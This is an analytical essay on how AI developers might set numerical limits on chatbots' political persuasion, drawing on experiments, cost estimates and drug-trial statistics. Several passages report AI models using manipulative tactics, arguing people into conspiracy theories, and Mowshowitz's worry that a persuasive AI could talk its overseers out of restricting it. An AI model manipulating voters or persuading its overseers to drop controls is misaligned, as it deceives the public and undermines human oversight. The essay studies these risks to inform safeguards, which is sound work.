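El-Sayed and colleagues recommend paying more attention to process harms, partly because people agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than that a particular outcome is bad. This reason is especially strong in politics, where millions of voters think the other side's victory is bad, so a developer that judged persuasion by its results would have to take sides. A developer can also look for manipulation directly in conversations, whereas results have many causes.

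Google's framework takes the other approach. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro explained that the framework focuses on outcome harms because it deals with capabilities. The company therefore judged whether the model was near the manipulation level mainly by its efficacy. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, but Google DeepMind saw no sign that these tactics made it more effective. The company planned to keep monitoring the behaviour, improve its automated tests and explore further safeguards.

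The two approaches can give opposite answers about the same chatbot. Suppose one developer bans any chatbot that moves opinion by more than 10 points, and another bans any chatbot that manipulates:

| Chatbot | Limit of 10 points | Ban on manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth and moves opinion by 15 points | Blocked | Allowed |
| Lies and moves opinion by 1 point | Allowed | Blocked |
| Overwhelms people with selected true facts and moves opinion by 15 points | Blocked | Disputed |

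Something close to the truthful chatbot exists. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes, while a control group discussed something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. They worked even on political theories, such as fraud in the 2020 presidential election.

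The journal Science later issued an expression of concern about the paper because the researchers had found inconsistencies in their dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand deposited corrected data covering 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190. The corrected data still showed a lasting reduction of about 20%.

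In the original analysis, belief on a 100-point scale fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in the other. A 10-point limit would therefore have kept an election office from using this chatbot to answer voters' doubts about the count, even though few people would object to how it persuades. According to *Just the Facts* (2026), such conversations work mainly by supplying relevant, well-reasoned evidence. Of the changes the researchers made to the AI's instructions, only telling it to persuade without facts and arguments substantially weakened the effect.

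Supporters of a strength limit can reply that a model this good at correcting false beliefs may be just as good at spreading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference, as belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9 with the ordinary version.

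However, when the researchers told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to debunk them stayed roughly the same, at 11 points. A limit on persuasive strength low enough to prevent the 11.9-point effect would have blocked the debunking too.

Costello and colleagues present the instruction as a proof of concept, not as protection against a determined user. A developer can add it to every campaign chatbot it hosts and check whether the chatbot obeys, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can delete it. The case for a strength limit is therefore much better when a developer is about to release a model's weights than when it is deciding whether to let a customer run a supervised chatbot.

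A chatbot that lies but moves opinion by only one point would pass any plausible limit on persuasive strength. The argument for tolerating its lies, that the harm is small and a developer's safety staff have more urgent work, is weak. A one-point average can mean that one voter in every hundred switched sides because of a lie, and a campaign may talk to a great many voters. The other 99 suffered a process harm too, if the chatbot tried to deceive them. Banning the lies also wouldn't burden an honest campaign, though finding them is difficult in practice.

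Suppose a chatbot argues for a new railway line. It makes 37 accurate claims about jobs and journey times but never mentions that the line would cost twice as much as the alternative. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms that can make persuasion harmful. They also say that arguing in technical language the listener can't follow is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. Presenting more facts than anyone has time to weigh could work in much the same way.

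The conspiracy experiments come close to testing whether mostly accurate statements can mislead people. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the participants' theories as false. When the AI was instructed to be truthful, the fact-checker rated only 5.9% of its claims in favour of those theories as false, yet belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points. The few false claims may have contributed, but a chatbot can apparently lead people towards a false conclusion with mostly accurate statements. A rule that only required each statement to be true would not prevent this.

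It is less clear whether a large number of facts persuades people by overwhelming them. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The more factual claims a persuader made, the more opinions moved. The researchers suggest three possible reasons:

- Each extra claim may persuade people a little more.
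- More claims may make it likelier that one of them is the argument a particular person finds convincing.
- People may take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

People are responding to reasons in the first two cases, but in the third they are relying on a mental shortcut. A chatbot that exploits that shortcut is manipulating them under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, even if every claim it makes is true. The data don't show which explanation is right. However, the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did, which counts against the idea that the AI simply overwhelmed people, because opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster.

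A developer could investigate further by giving two groups the same number of accurate claims, but making half of one group's claims trivial or irrelevant. If both groups were equally persuaded, much of the persuasive effect would come from the number of claims.

Selecting facts is also a normal part of advocacy, and nobody expects a campaign leaflet to list the opponent's best arguments. A ban on selecting facts would rule out most campaigning. But voters can question a chatbot, so a developer can enforce a narrower rule. The chatbot may argue for its own side, but it has to answer honestly when someone asks what the railway will cost or what the other side says.

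### Compared with what

A developer that decides to limit strength still has to choose a baseline, and each candidate answers a different question.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No message, or a neutral chat | The model's whole influence on the voter | Includes influence that ordinary campaigning would have had anyway |
| A leaflet or fact sheet | What the model adds to a written case | Depends on how good the leaflet is |
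| A campaign advertisement | What changes if a campaign replaces advertisements with chatbots | People usually spend much longer with a chatbot |
| A skilled canvasser | Whether the model is better than a professional | Ignores how few skilled canvassers there are |
| Another available model | What this particular release adds | Gets stronger as other companies release better models |

The best argument for using the neutral chat as a baseline is that it stays the same, so a 12-point effect will mean the same thing next year however persuasive advertisements or rival models become. It also suits anyone worried about process harm, because a deceived voter is no better off if an advertisement would have deceived her too.

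Those who prefer to compare a model with an advertisement or a canvasser argue that campaigns already try to persuade voters, so a developer should count only what its model adds. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen and colleagues argued that without a comparison with human campaigning, nobody could tell whether language models were a new threat to democracy. They found no consistent evidence that a chatbot persuaded people better than a campaign video, so the models of early 2025 would have passed this standard.

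Less than a year later, Chen, Kalla and Le found that newer chatbots did beat the videos. Better models are probably part of the reason, but the chatbots also behaved differently. In the earlier experiments, they followed instructions drawn from canvassing, such as to listen, build rapport and use simple language, and typically wrote about 260 to 280 words. In the August 2025 experiment, they wrote about 614 words. A developer that kept the older instructions might have concluded that little had changed.

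A model's measured uplift also depends on the human-made material it is compared with. For their first experiment, Chen and colleagues chose a three-minute video of a teacher because it had been unusually persuasive in earlier research. That was a sensible way to give people a fair chance against the AI, but a developer that wanted its model to pass could also choose a strong video to make the model's uplift look smaller. A threshold should therefore specify the exact video or leaflet, not just the type.

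Comparing a model with a canvasser also ignores scale. A model that only equals a good canvasser has zero uplift, so it stays under any limit. But good canvassers are scarce, and a campaign can run as many copies of the model as it can pay for. OpenAI's original persuasion scale accounted for this by treating even typical human ability as significant when it is available cheaply and in unlimited quantities.

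### When rivals set the standard

Google uses two baselines at different stages. It defines its manipulation level relative to a world without generative AI, so that baseline doesn't change when competitors release new models. But when Google judges whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, it may also reason that its own release adds little risk if a rival's equally capable model is already available with poor safeguards.

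The second comparison can let the total risk rise step by step:

1. Company A releases a highly manipulative model with a filter that a determined campaign can easily get round.
2. Company B has an equally manipulative model and could build a better filter, but this would cost money and annoy customers. It reasons that campaigns can already use A's model, and releases its own with a similar weak filter.
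3. Company C makes the same argument, now pointing to both A and B.
4. When A reviews its filter, it finds that no competitor has a better one and leaves it as it is.

Each company can truthfully claim that its decision added little. But campaigns now have three suppliers competing on price, nobody has built the better filter, and the risk is considerably higher than it would be without generative AI. The models can also become more persuasive over time if each company treats a slightly stronger model as "similarly capable".

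This reasoning has a serious defence. If a campaign can get an equally good model elsewhere, a company that refuses to serve it loses the business without changing what voters hear. The campaign may also move to a company that monitors its customers less. Google argues that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

The defence is strongest when the rival model is open-weight, because people who have downloaded a copy can keep using it whatever its developer does next. It is weaker when the rival model runs on Company A's own servers, because A could improve its safeguards or withdraw the model next month. Company B would be assuming that A will do neither. A second supplier also adds to the risk even if its model is no better, since campaigns can turn to it if the first supplier cuts them off. It may also have far more users, a more trusted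 name or lower prices.

A developer could reduce the problem by using the fixed baseline to decide whether a model needs safeguards, and the comparison with rivals only to judge whether refusing a customer would achieve anything. If it published both results, outsiders could at least see when uplift over the fixed baseline was rising while uplift over rivals stayed near zero.

### Per person or in total

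So far the argument has been about how much a message changes the people who receive it. A campaign also has to get the message to them, and this can matter more. Chen and colleagues combine the two by estimating what a campaign would spend on each person it persuades:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ lasting effect per person reached

A "persuaded voter" here means one extra supporter of a policy about a month after the message. The policy was college tuition for undocumented immigrants, so the term doesn't mean that anyone changed their vote.

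In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, both the chatbot and the teacher's video still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after a month. But participants had to watch the video and pay attention to it, which people at home rarely do. So the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of such an effect would remain in an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of about 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, which reduced the advertisement's effect to 0.05 points. They made no such reduction for the chatbot.

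| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot appears cheaper only because the assumptions differ. With the experts' median answer, the advertisement's lasting effect would be 0.7 points and its cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far below any of the chatbot figures. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14% of its survey value, it would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

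It is reasonable to discount the advertisement's effect more than the chatbot's, because a person who answers an advertisement and types messages to a chatbot is paying attention, while someone waiting for a YouTube video to start may not be. But Chen and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that paid survey participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. The chatbot's effect should therefore shrink too, though nobody knows by how much. If the advertisement kept 1% of its effect, the chatbot would have to keep between about half and three quarters of its own to be cheaper.

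Chen and colleagues concluded in May 2025 that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater mass-persuasion threat than existing methods. The main obstacle was reaching enough people. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and fewer than 1% of the people who saw a paid Meta advertisement had a real exchange with the chatbot. By contrast, YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million viewers.

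#### The sceptical case

Some researchers expect the total effect to stay small however well the models argue. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI did not have the dramatic effect on the results that many had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. They also argue in a shorter Reuters Institute article, *Generative AI and elections*, that mass persuasion is inherently difficult.

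Two of those challenges are attention and loyalty. Many people ignore political messages, and many of those who listen already know which party they support. The small effects on candidate choice in the United States fit this view, as does Kalla and Broockman's finding that ordinary campaign contact has no average effect on which candidate people choose. Even Hackenburg and colleagues, whose experiments found some of the largest AI effects, accept much of the argument. They note that AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle, that people's exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness, and that it is hard to get people to talk about politics for 14 minutes without paying them.

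This is good evidence against the prediction that chatbots will soon decide national elections. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because few campaigns had persuasive chatbots in 2024. We also can't tell from an election result whether AI changed a small share of voters' minds. Loyalty also does less to prevent persuasion in a party primary, a local race or a referendum on an unfamiliar subject. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI models' lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

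The sceptics' point about attention applies least to the companies that make the chatbots. Chen and colleagues estimate that running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, and that nearly all the remaining cost went on finding people to talk to. A company whose chatbot already has hundreds of millions of users would avoid most of that cost. If it could achieve the same lasting effect of 5 points, it would spend about $1 per persuaded voter. That figure is optimistic, because people who ask a chatbot for help with a recipe have not agreed to hear a political argument, and some would trust it less if they noticed a bias.

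The two ways of judging danger are also connected. If a model's lasting effect doubles, the cost per persuaded voter halves, and a campaign has more reason to pay for reach. A developer can measure the effect before release but can only guess at the reach, which is a practical reason to base the threshold on the effect. Reach still matters when deciding how strict the threshold should be, because a model gets the same score whether a town council candidate uses it to talk to 200 neighbours or a national party uses it to text 20 million people.

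### One side or both

If both candidates in an election used the same chatbot, reached similar numbers of undecided voters and persuaded them equally well, their gains would roughly cancel out. If campaigns normally work this way, persuasion becomes dangerous mainly when one side has a tool the other lacks.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich campaigns, large companies and governments might get the best systems first and use them against weaker opponents. Or everyone might have access, but the developers could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Equal access for campaigns would solve the first problem but not the second.

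A campaign without AI would struggle to match one with AI by hiring talented people, at least in text conversations. In their first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each of 275 human persuaders, including world champion debaters, and none did better than the AI average.

Cheap AI could also make politics more equal. A small charity can't afford a team of canvassers, but it might afford a chatbot. If developers ban campaign chatbots, the candidates who already have money, staff and name recognition keep their advantage. Anyone who thinks the danger lies in unequal access should therefore prefer a rule that gives every candidate the same tool over a ban.

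People who worry about total persuasion reply, first, that equal access does not guarantee equal effects. In the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, all the models had larger effects when they argued for the liberal side, for reasons that remain unclear. If one side's chatbot moves opinion by 12 points and the other's by 4, the first side gains even if both use the same model under the same rules.

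Opposing effects can also cancel out in the vote count while still harming individual voters. If one candidate's chatbot wins over 1,000 voters with lies about pensions and the other's wins over 1,000 with lies about immigration, neither candidate gains an advantage, but 2,000 people have voted based on false information. Equal access is therefore a much better answer to fears about honest persuasion than to fears about manipulation.

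If both chatbots are honest, competition might even help. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed, because it persuades by supplying so much information. They add that this depends on what the AI replaces. Some of the models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A chatbot that makes a few errors might improve on a misleading leaflet, but leave someone less well informed if they would otherwise have read a careful newspaper article.

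#### Can people undo it later?

Opposing campaigns can correct each other only if someone has time to notice a misleading message, answer it and reach the people who believed it. People who consider persuasion less urgent than biological weapons or cyberattacks often argue that this is possible because opinions change gradually and can change back. Google makes a similar argument when it recommends only moderate security for highly manipulative models.

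The experiments offer some support. After Costello and colleagues used an AI to promote conspiracy theories, they told participants that it had misled them and used a second AI to rebut its false claims. In the experiment with the unrestricted model, belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. Corrections can also come quickly. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations with language models in the days after the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. The conversations reduced belief in new conspiracy theories compared with control groups, who chatted about an unrelated topic or read a fact sheet.

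However, in the first of these studies, researchers immediately corrected every misled participant and admitted the deception. Voters normally get no such admission and may never hear from the other side.

Mowshowitz objects that a harm is reversible only if people want to reverse it, and a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince them not to. It might persuade the public, or the company's own staff, that it was harmless and needed no restrictions. In theory they could still turn it off, but would no longer see a reason to. Mowshowitz thinks this problem would begin well below OpenAI's old critical level, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

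Present models seem to be far from this, because their effects shrink over months and people accept corrections. But one finding from the conspiracy experiments points in the direction Mowshowitz fears. People whom the unrestricted AI had argued into a conspiracy theory ended up trusting AI slightly more than people whom it had argued out of one. They also rated its arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative. This suggests that people don't automatically become suspicious of a chatbot that misleads them.

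El-Sayed and colleagues warn that a long relationship with an AI allows it to influence someone in steps too small to notice. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users grow to trust them and feel attached to them. Most of the experiments tested a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so their reassuring results about correction may not apply to a chatbot that someone has consulted every day for a year.

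Elections add a deadline for correcting misleading claims. If a chatbot misleads voters in March, opponents and journalists have months to respond before a November vote, but if it does so in the last week, even a fully effective correction may arrive after people have voted.

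## How could a lab derive and defend a particular threshold?

To set a numerical threshold, a developer has to start from an outcome it would not accept and work back to something it can test. Google sets its critical levels roughly this way. It identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines each level as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. It has not used this method to set a number for persuasion, and it concedes that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. CSIS recommends also specifying who would use the model and what resources they already have. A national party with millions of phone numbers and a familiar name is much closer to swinging an election than a student with the same chatbot.

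A developer could set the threshold by comparing the model with existing campaigning, restricting how the model persuades, or calculating how large an effect on an election would be tolerable.

### No more persuasive than existing campaigns

OpenAI used a comparison of this kind for GPT-4o. It set its thresholds in advance, then tested the model's articles and chatbots against articles by professional writers on selected political topics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the AI material was no more persuasive overall but beat the human material in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated text as medium risk, just above the threshold. It rated voice as low risk after testing it on more than 3,800 people in states with safe Senate races. In that test, AI conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person.

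GPT-4o's text matched human writing on average and exceeded it in the comparisons where the model did best. A campaign can choose its topics, so a threshold based on the average may be too lenient.

The choice of human matters too. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each group of human persuaders would have set a different limit:

| Human standard | Effect compared with a neutral chat |
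|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |

In the experiments with debaters, the AI models averaged 13.9 points, and the best estimate for any individual human was 9.9. All four limits would therefore rule out an unrestricted chatbot built on those models. A version restricted to a debater's speed and message length would stay within the highest limit but exceed the canvassers' limit.

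A parity rule is easy to defend because the developer doesn't need a theory of elections. The developer claims only that its chatbot is no more persuasive than something society already accepts. But the rule assumes that existing practice is acceptable, and that the same level of persuasion stays acceptable when a campaign can run a million copies of the chatbot.

A developer could also pass by running a careless experiment. Suppose a chatbot is really 6 points more persuasive than an advertisement, but half the participants in both groups pay no attention. The measured gap would be about 3 points. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial which is bad at detecting differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are. This helps a company that wants to show two drugs are similar,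 but not one that wants to show its drug is better. The agency's preferred check is a third group that receives a placebo. For persuasion, this would be a group that sees no political message. If the advertisement moved opinion in earlier research but barely moves it compared with this group, the experiment probably wasn't sensitive enough to clear the chatbot.

### Limits on means

A developer might instead allow honest persuasion at any strength and regulate only the method. It could require a campaign chatbot to disclose who is paying for it, make accurate claims and avoid a list of manipulative tactics.

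This approach also needs numbers, because no model follows such rules perfectly. The AI models in the 2026 experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. At 95% accuracy, almost two of those would be false. Even at 99%, a campaign that held 10,000 conversations would make about 3,700 false claims. A rule against any manipulative tactics would probably exclude every current model. Akbulut and colleagues told a chatbot not to deceive anyone, and it still used at least one listed tactic in 8.8% of its replies.

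A sensible developer would treat some errors more strictly than others. A wrong polling date can cause someone to miss the vote, so the chatbot should take such facts directly from an official source. For disputed claims about the economy, a small error rate may be tolerable.

Percentages are also easy to game. A chatbot that makes 37 claims, four of them false, is 89% accurate. Adding 43 true but trivial claims raises its accuracy to 95%, but the voter still hears the same four falsehoods. A limit on false claims per conversation would prevent this, but the chatbot could still mislead voters by choosing which true facts to present.

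Writing a limit into the model's instructions may not be enough either. When Hackenburg and colleagues told their models how long messages should be, some kept writing too much and others too little, so the researchers had to reset the target every day to get the right average. A developer that promises short messages should enforce the limit in software.

Limits on the means of persuasion suit political speech better than the other approaches because they don't penalise a campaign for having a good case. They also protect voters, who are poor at spotting false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the models. But a completely honest chatbot could still decide an election if only one side had access to it.

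### Working back from an election

Suppose a developer decides that no campaign should be able to use its model to move the winning margin by more than one percentage point. The following calculation is illustrative and does not come from any company's policy:

change in margin ≈ 2 × share of voters engaged × share of them switched × share of the effect that lasts

The 2 is there because a voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. "Switched" means the net number of voters who switched.

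Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that roughly 40% of a conversation's effect on opinion remained after a month. If the same share of the effect on votes remains and the campaign engages 5% of voters, the chatbot must initially switch 25% of those voters to move the margin by one point (0.01 ÷ (2 × 0.05 × 0.4) = 0.25). If the campaign engages 40% of voters, initially switching about 3% of them is enough.

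The share of the persuasive effect that lasts depends mainly on timing. The 14% below is the share that remained after five to ten months in the 2026 experiments, and 100% is for conversations just before people vote.

| Voters engaged | Must switch if 14% lasts | Must switch if 40% lasts | Must switch if 100% lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Impossible | Impossible | 50% |
| 5% | 71% | 25% | 10% |
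| 20% | 18% | 6% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 9% | 3% | 1.3% |

The same model can therefore be far below the threshold for one client and above it for another, so a threshold based on elections has to depend on the deployment as well as the model. Google considers how widely it will deploy the model only later, when it judges the risk that remains after safeguards.

Chen and colleagues estimated that showing their Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million real conversations. Even if every one of those people switched sides and 40% of the effect lasted, the margin among the 130 million would move by about 0.7 points. A one-point standard would therefore allow a campaign that recruits people this way any amount of persuasion, and only limits on its methods would restrict it. By contrast, a company whose assistant already talked to 40% of voters would reach the threshold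 at a persuasion rate of about 3%. That is close to the effects on stated votes that Lin and colleagues found in the United States, and well below those they found in Canada.

#### Where judgement enters

The one-point standard is a political judgement. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of almost six million, so that standard would not have protected the result. A standard of a tenth of a point would divide every figure in the table by ten. At 40% engagement the threshold would then be about 0.3%, too small for any affordable experiment to measure reliably.

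A developer must also decide how to translate survey answers into votes. If only 14% of a chatbot's effect on survey answers carried over to votes, which is the typical expert guess for YouTube advertisements, every threshold would be seven times looser. There is little evidence that this figure fits chatbots, and a cautious developer would assume the full effect carries over until it had results from real campaigns.

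The formula leaves out turnout. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could stay within a limit on vote switching and still get many existing supporters to vote. If it engaged 20% of the electorate and got an extra 5% of those people to vote, all for the same candidate, the margin would move by about a percentage point. Many people would welcome this as participation, so a developer has to decide whether its unacceptable outcome is any change in the margin or only a change caused by vote switching.

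Campaigns could exploit the calculation too. A client might promise to talk to people a month before the election but hold most of the conversations on the last weekend, when the threshold should be 60% lower. Several groups supporting the same candidate could each stay under the limit but exceed it together. A developer should count all groups working for the same side together and calculate the threshold for the last day the chatbot will run.

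#### Adding an opposing campaign

If the other side also uses a chatbot, the two effects partly cancel out:

change in margin ≈ 2 × share that lasts × (A's engaged × A's switched − B's engaged × B's switched)

Suppose campaigns A and B each use a chatbot that switches 6.25% of the people it engages, and 40% of the effect lasts. If both campaigns engage 20% of voters, the margin does not move. If A engages 20% and B only 5%, the margin moves 0.75 points toward A. If both engage 20% but A's chatbot switches 6% and B's switches 3%, the margin moves about half a point toward A.

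The possibility that an opponent will respond with its own chatbot is a poor reason to loosen the threshold in advance, because the developer doesn't know whether the opponent will have the money, the time or a good enough list of voters to do so. It is safer to calculate each campaign's limit as though the other side had no chatbot, and to offer both sides the same terms.

### Using the upper limit

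Once it has a threshold, the developer needs a rule for comparing it with an uncertain test result. Accepting the model whenever the best estimate is below the threshold would be too generous, because a model exactly at the threshold would pass half the time by luck. A stricter rule is:

permit the use only if the upper confidence limit is below the threshold minus a margin for stronger elicitation

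The upper confidence limit is the top of the 95% confidence interval. The lab subtracts the extra margin because a campaign may find better prompts or tools than the lab did.

Suppose a lab runs an experiment with about 2,200 people in each group and estimates that its chatbot switches 4% of the people it talks to. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so the upper limit is roughly 7%. The lab subtracts one point for elicitation and assumes that 40% of the effect lasts.

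| Voters engaged | Threshold | After subtracting one point | Best estimate of 4% | Upper limit of 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 24% | Passes | Passes |
| 20% | 6.25% | 5.25% | Passes | Fails |
| 40% | 3.1% | 2.1% | Fails | Fails |

In the middle case, the chatbot fails because this rule requires the developer to prove that it is safe enough, and the lab has not done so. The result does not show that the chatbot is too persuasive. With the same estimate, the lab would need about 12,300 people in each group to pass.

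Published results show the same problem. In the November 2025 experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, Gemini 3 scored 14.7 points of opinion change and Grok 4 scored 11.8. With a threshold of 15 points, both would pass on their best estimates but fail on the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which were about 23 and 18. On the minimum wage alone, however, Grok 4's estimate was 10.7 and its upper end about 13.4, so it would pass on both. The margin of error is smaller partly because a test on one issue ignores how much the effect varies between issues. A developer could exploit this by testing only one issue, so the threshold should specify a range of issues and require the confidence interval to reflect the variation between them.

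The size of the elicitation margin is largely guesswork. In the experiments described earlier, letting a second model choose among draft replies added only about 0.6 points to the opinion change that commercial models produced, but the choice between two prompts changed GPT-5's result by more than 9 points. A one-point deduction is therefore reasonable only if the lab has already searched hard for the best prompt, and a lab that tried just one should subtract much more.

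### What medicine does

Medical researchers use a similar rule to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. Before the trial, they choose the largest loss of benefit they would accept, called the non-inferiority margin. Afterward, they check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference between the drugs lies on the acceptable side of that margin. A persuasion test would reverse the direction, since the developer wants to show that its chatbot is not much *more* persuasive than an advertisement. The EMA describes a close equivalent for side effects, where a company must rule out an unacceptably large increase in risk.

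In the 2026 experiments, for example, the AI held to human speed and length had the same estimated effect as the coached debaters, with a confidence interval for the difference from −1.7 to +1.6 points. With a margin of 2 points, a developer could conclude that this AI was not meaningfully more persuasive than the debaters, but a margin of 1 point would not support that conclusion because the interval extends above it.

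The European Medicines Agency also takes a cautious view of old evidence. In its example, earlier trials put an existing drug's advantage over a placebo between 10 and 16 points. The agency uses the low end, 10, so a margin of 4 preserves at least 60% of the benefit. A developer could set a limit based on past advertisements the same way. The immigration video tested by Chen, Kalla and Le had a 13.5-point effect, with a confidence interval from about 11 to 16. The cautious limit would be 11, because the video's true effect may be that low.

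Some of the agency's advice applies almost directly to AI developers. It strongly discourages companies from changing a margin after seeing the results. It also says that when no feasible trial can rule out a difference that matters, a company shouldn't pick a margin merely because it is achievable. A lab that can afford only 200 participants per group should therefore admit that it can't show the chatbot is acceptable for that use, rather than adopt a threshold loose enough for a small test to meet. A company also shouldn't widen its margin to allow for a benefit it hasn't yet demonstrated, such as better-informed voters.

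The comparison with drug trials fails when a lab has to choose the margin. Drug researchers can ask doctors and patients how much loss of benefit matters and look at the results of earlier trials. Even so, the EMA wrote in its previous guideline that no single rule could cover every clinical situation. Political researchers have no agreed way to measure how much harm a point of persuasion does, and a margin that one party considers trivial might be enough to make the other lose an election.

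American regulators have used upper limits to create more than one tier. The US Food and Drug Administration's recommendations in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) addressed the fear that new diabetes drugs might cause heart attacks and strokes. They used the risk ratio, which is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it.

| Upper limit of the risk ratio | What the FDA recommended |
|---|---|
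| 1.8 or more | More evidence before applying for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Approval if the benefits justified it, then usually another trial |
| Below 1.3 | Approval if the benefits justified it, usually with no further heart trial |

The agency added that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper limit was below 1.8. A persuasion rule could likewise use both the best estimate and the upper limit.

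Mezher (2020), in *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*, reports that the FDA introduced this rule after a 2007 analysis raised concerns about the drug Avandia, and that none of the heart trials in the following years found an increased risk. In 2020 the FDA proposed replacing the rule with a broader approach to safety. The trials may have been an expensive precaution against a danger that most of the drugs did not pose, although companies may also have abandoned riskier drugs that they expected to fail the trials. Anyone setting a persuasion threshold should decide in advance what evidence would justify relaxing it.

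### A tiered rule for campaigns

A developer could limit both how a model persuades and how much it persuades, and make these limits stricter as people do less of the work between the model and the voter. The tiers below are illustrative, but the idea of two limits with safeguards between them comes from Koessler and colleagues. A ban on deception would apply at every tier.

| Use | Illustrative rule |
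|---|---|
| Internal research and simulated polling | No limit on persuasive effect |
| Speeches and scripts that a person edits and delivers | No limit on persuasive effect |
| The same message sent to many people | A person approves it, and the model's messages are no more persuasive than a specified advertisement |
| Individually written messages and chatbots | The upper limit is below the threshold for the number of voters engaged, and the developer checks a sample for accuracy |
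| Agents that choose whom to contact and what to say | No use until the developer has tested the whole system |

Mass messages need less scrutiny than chatbot conversations because opponents and journalists can read the messages and reply. Chatbot conversations are private, so the developer may be the only outsider able to check them.

Agents need a separate test because they can change the numbers in the calculation. An agent that learns which voters are easiest to persuade will switch more votes than an experiment on randomly chosen people would predict. Working America used its early canvassing experiments in a similar way, and an agent could repeat that process every day.

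A developer can cap the number of conversations a chatbot has instead of refusing political use or allowing it without limit. In the illustration above, the chatbot's upper limit was 7%, or 8% with the allowance for elicitation. At that strength, it could talk to about 16% of voters before the possible change in the margin reached one point. In an election with two million voters, the developer could allow about 310,000 conversations and then switch the chatbot off. A cap is easier to enforce than a client's promise about reach, because the developer can count conversations on its own servers.

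### The cost of mistakes

A strict rule prevents more harm but blocks more harmless uses. The table shows how often a chatbot would pass in the illustrative case where a campaign engages 20% of voters, the limit after the deduction is 5.25%, and the standard error is 1.5 points.

| Share the chatbot really switches | Passes if the best estimate must be below the limit | Passes if the upper limit must be below it |
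|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 58% |
| 4% | 80% | 13% |
| 5.25% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 7% | 12% | Less than 0.1% |

Under the upper-limit rule, the chatbot that switches 7% almost never passes, but the one that switches 2%, which is well within the limit, fails more than 40% of the time. In a larger experiment, with about 12,300 people in each group, the 2% chatbot would almost always pass.

A developer that wrongly refuses a campaign does serious harm, because the refusal restricts legitimate speech and hurts poorer campaigns most. Wrongly permitting a chatbot can change who governs. The people affected can't rerun the election once the developer discovers either mistake.

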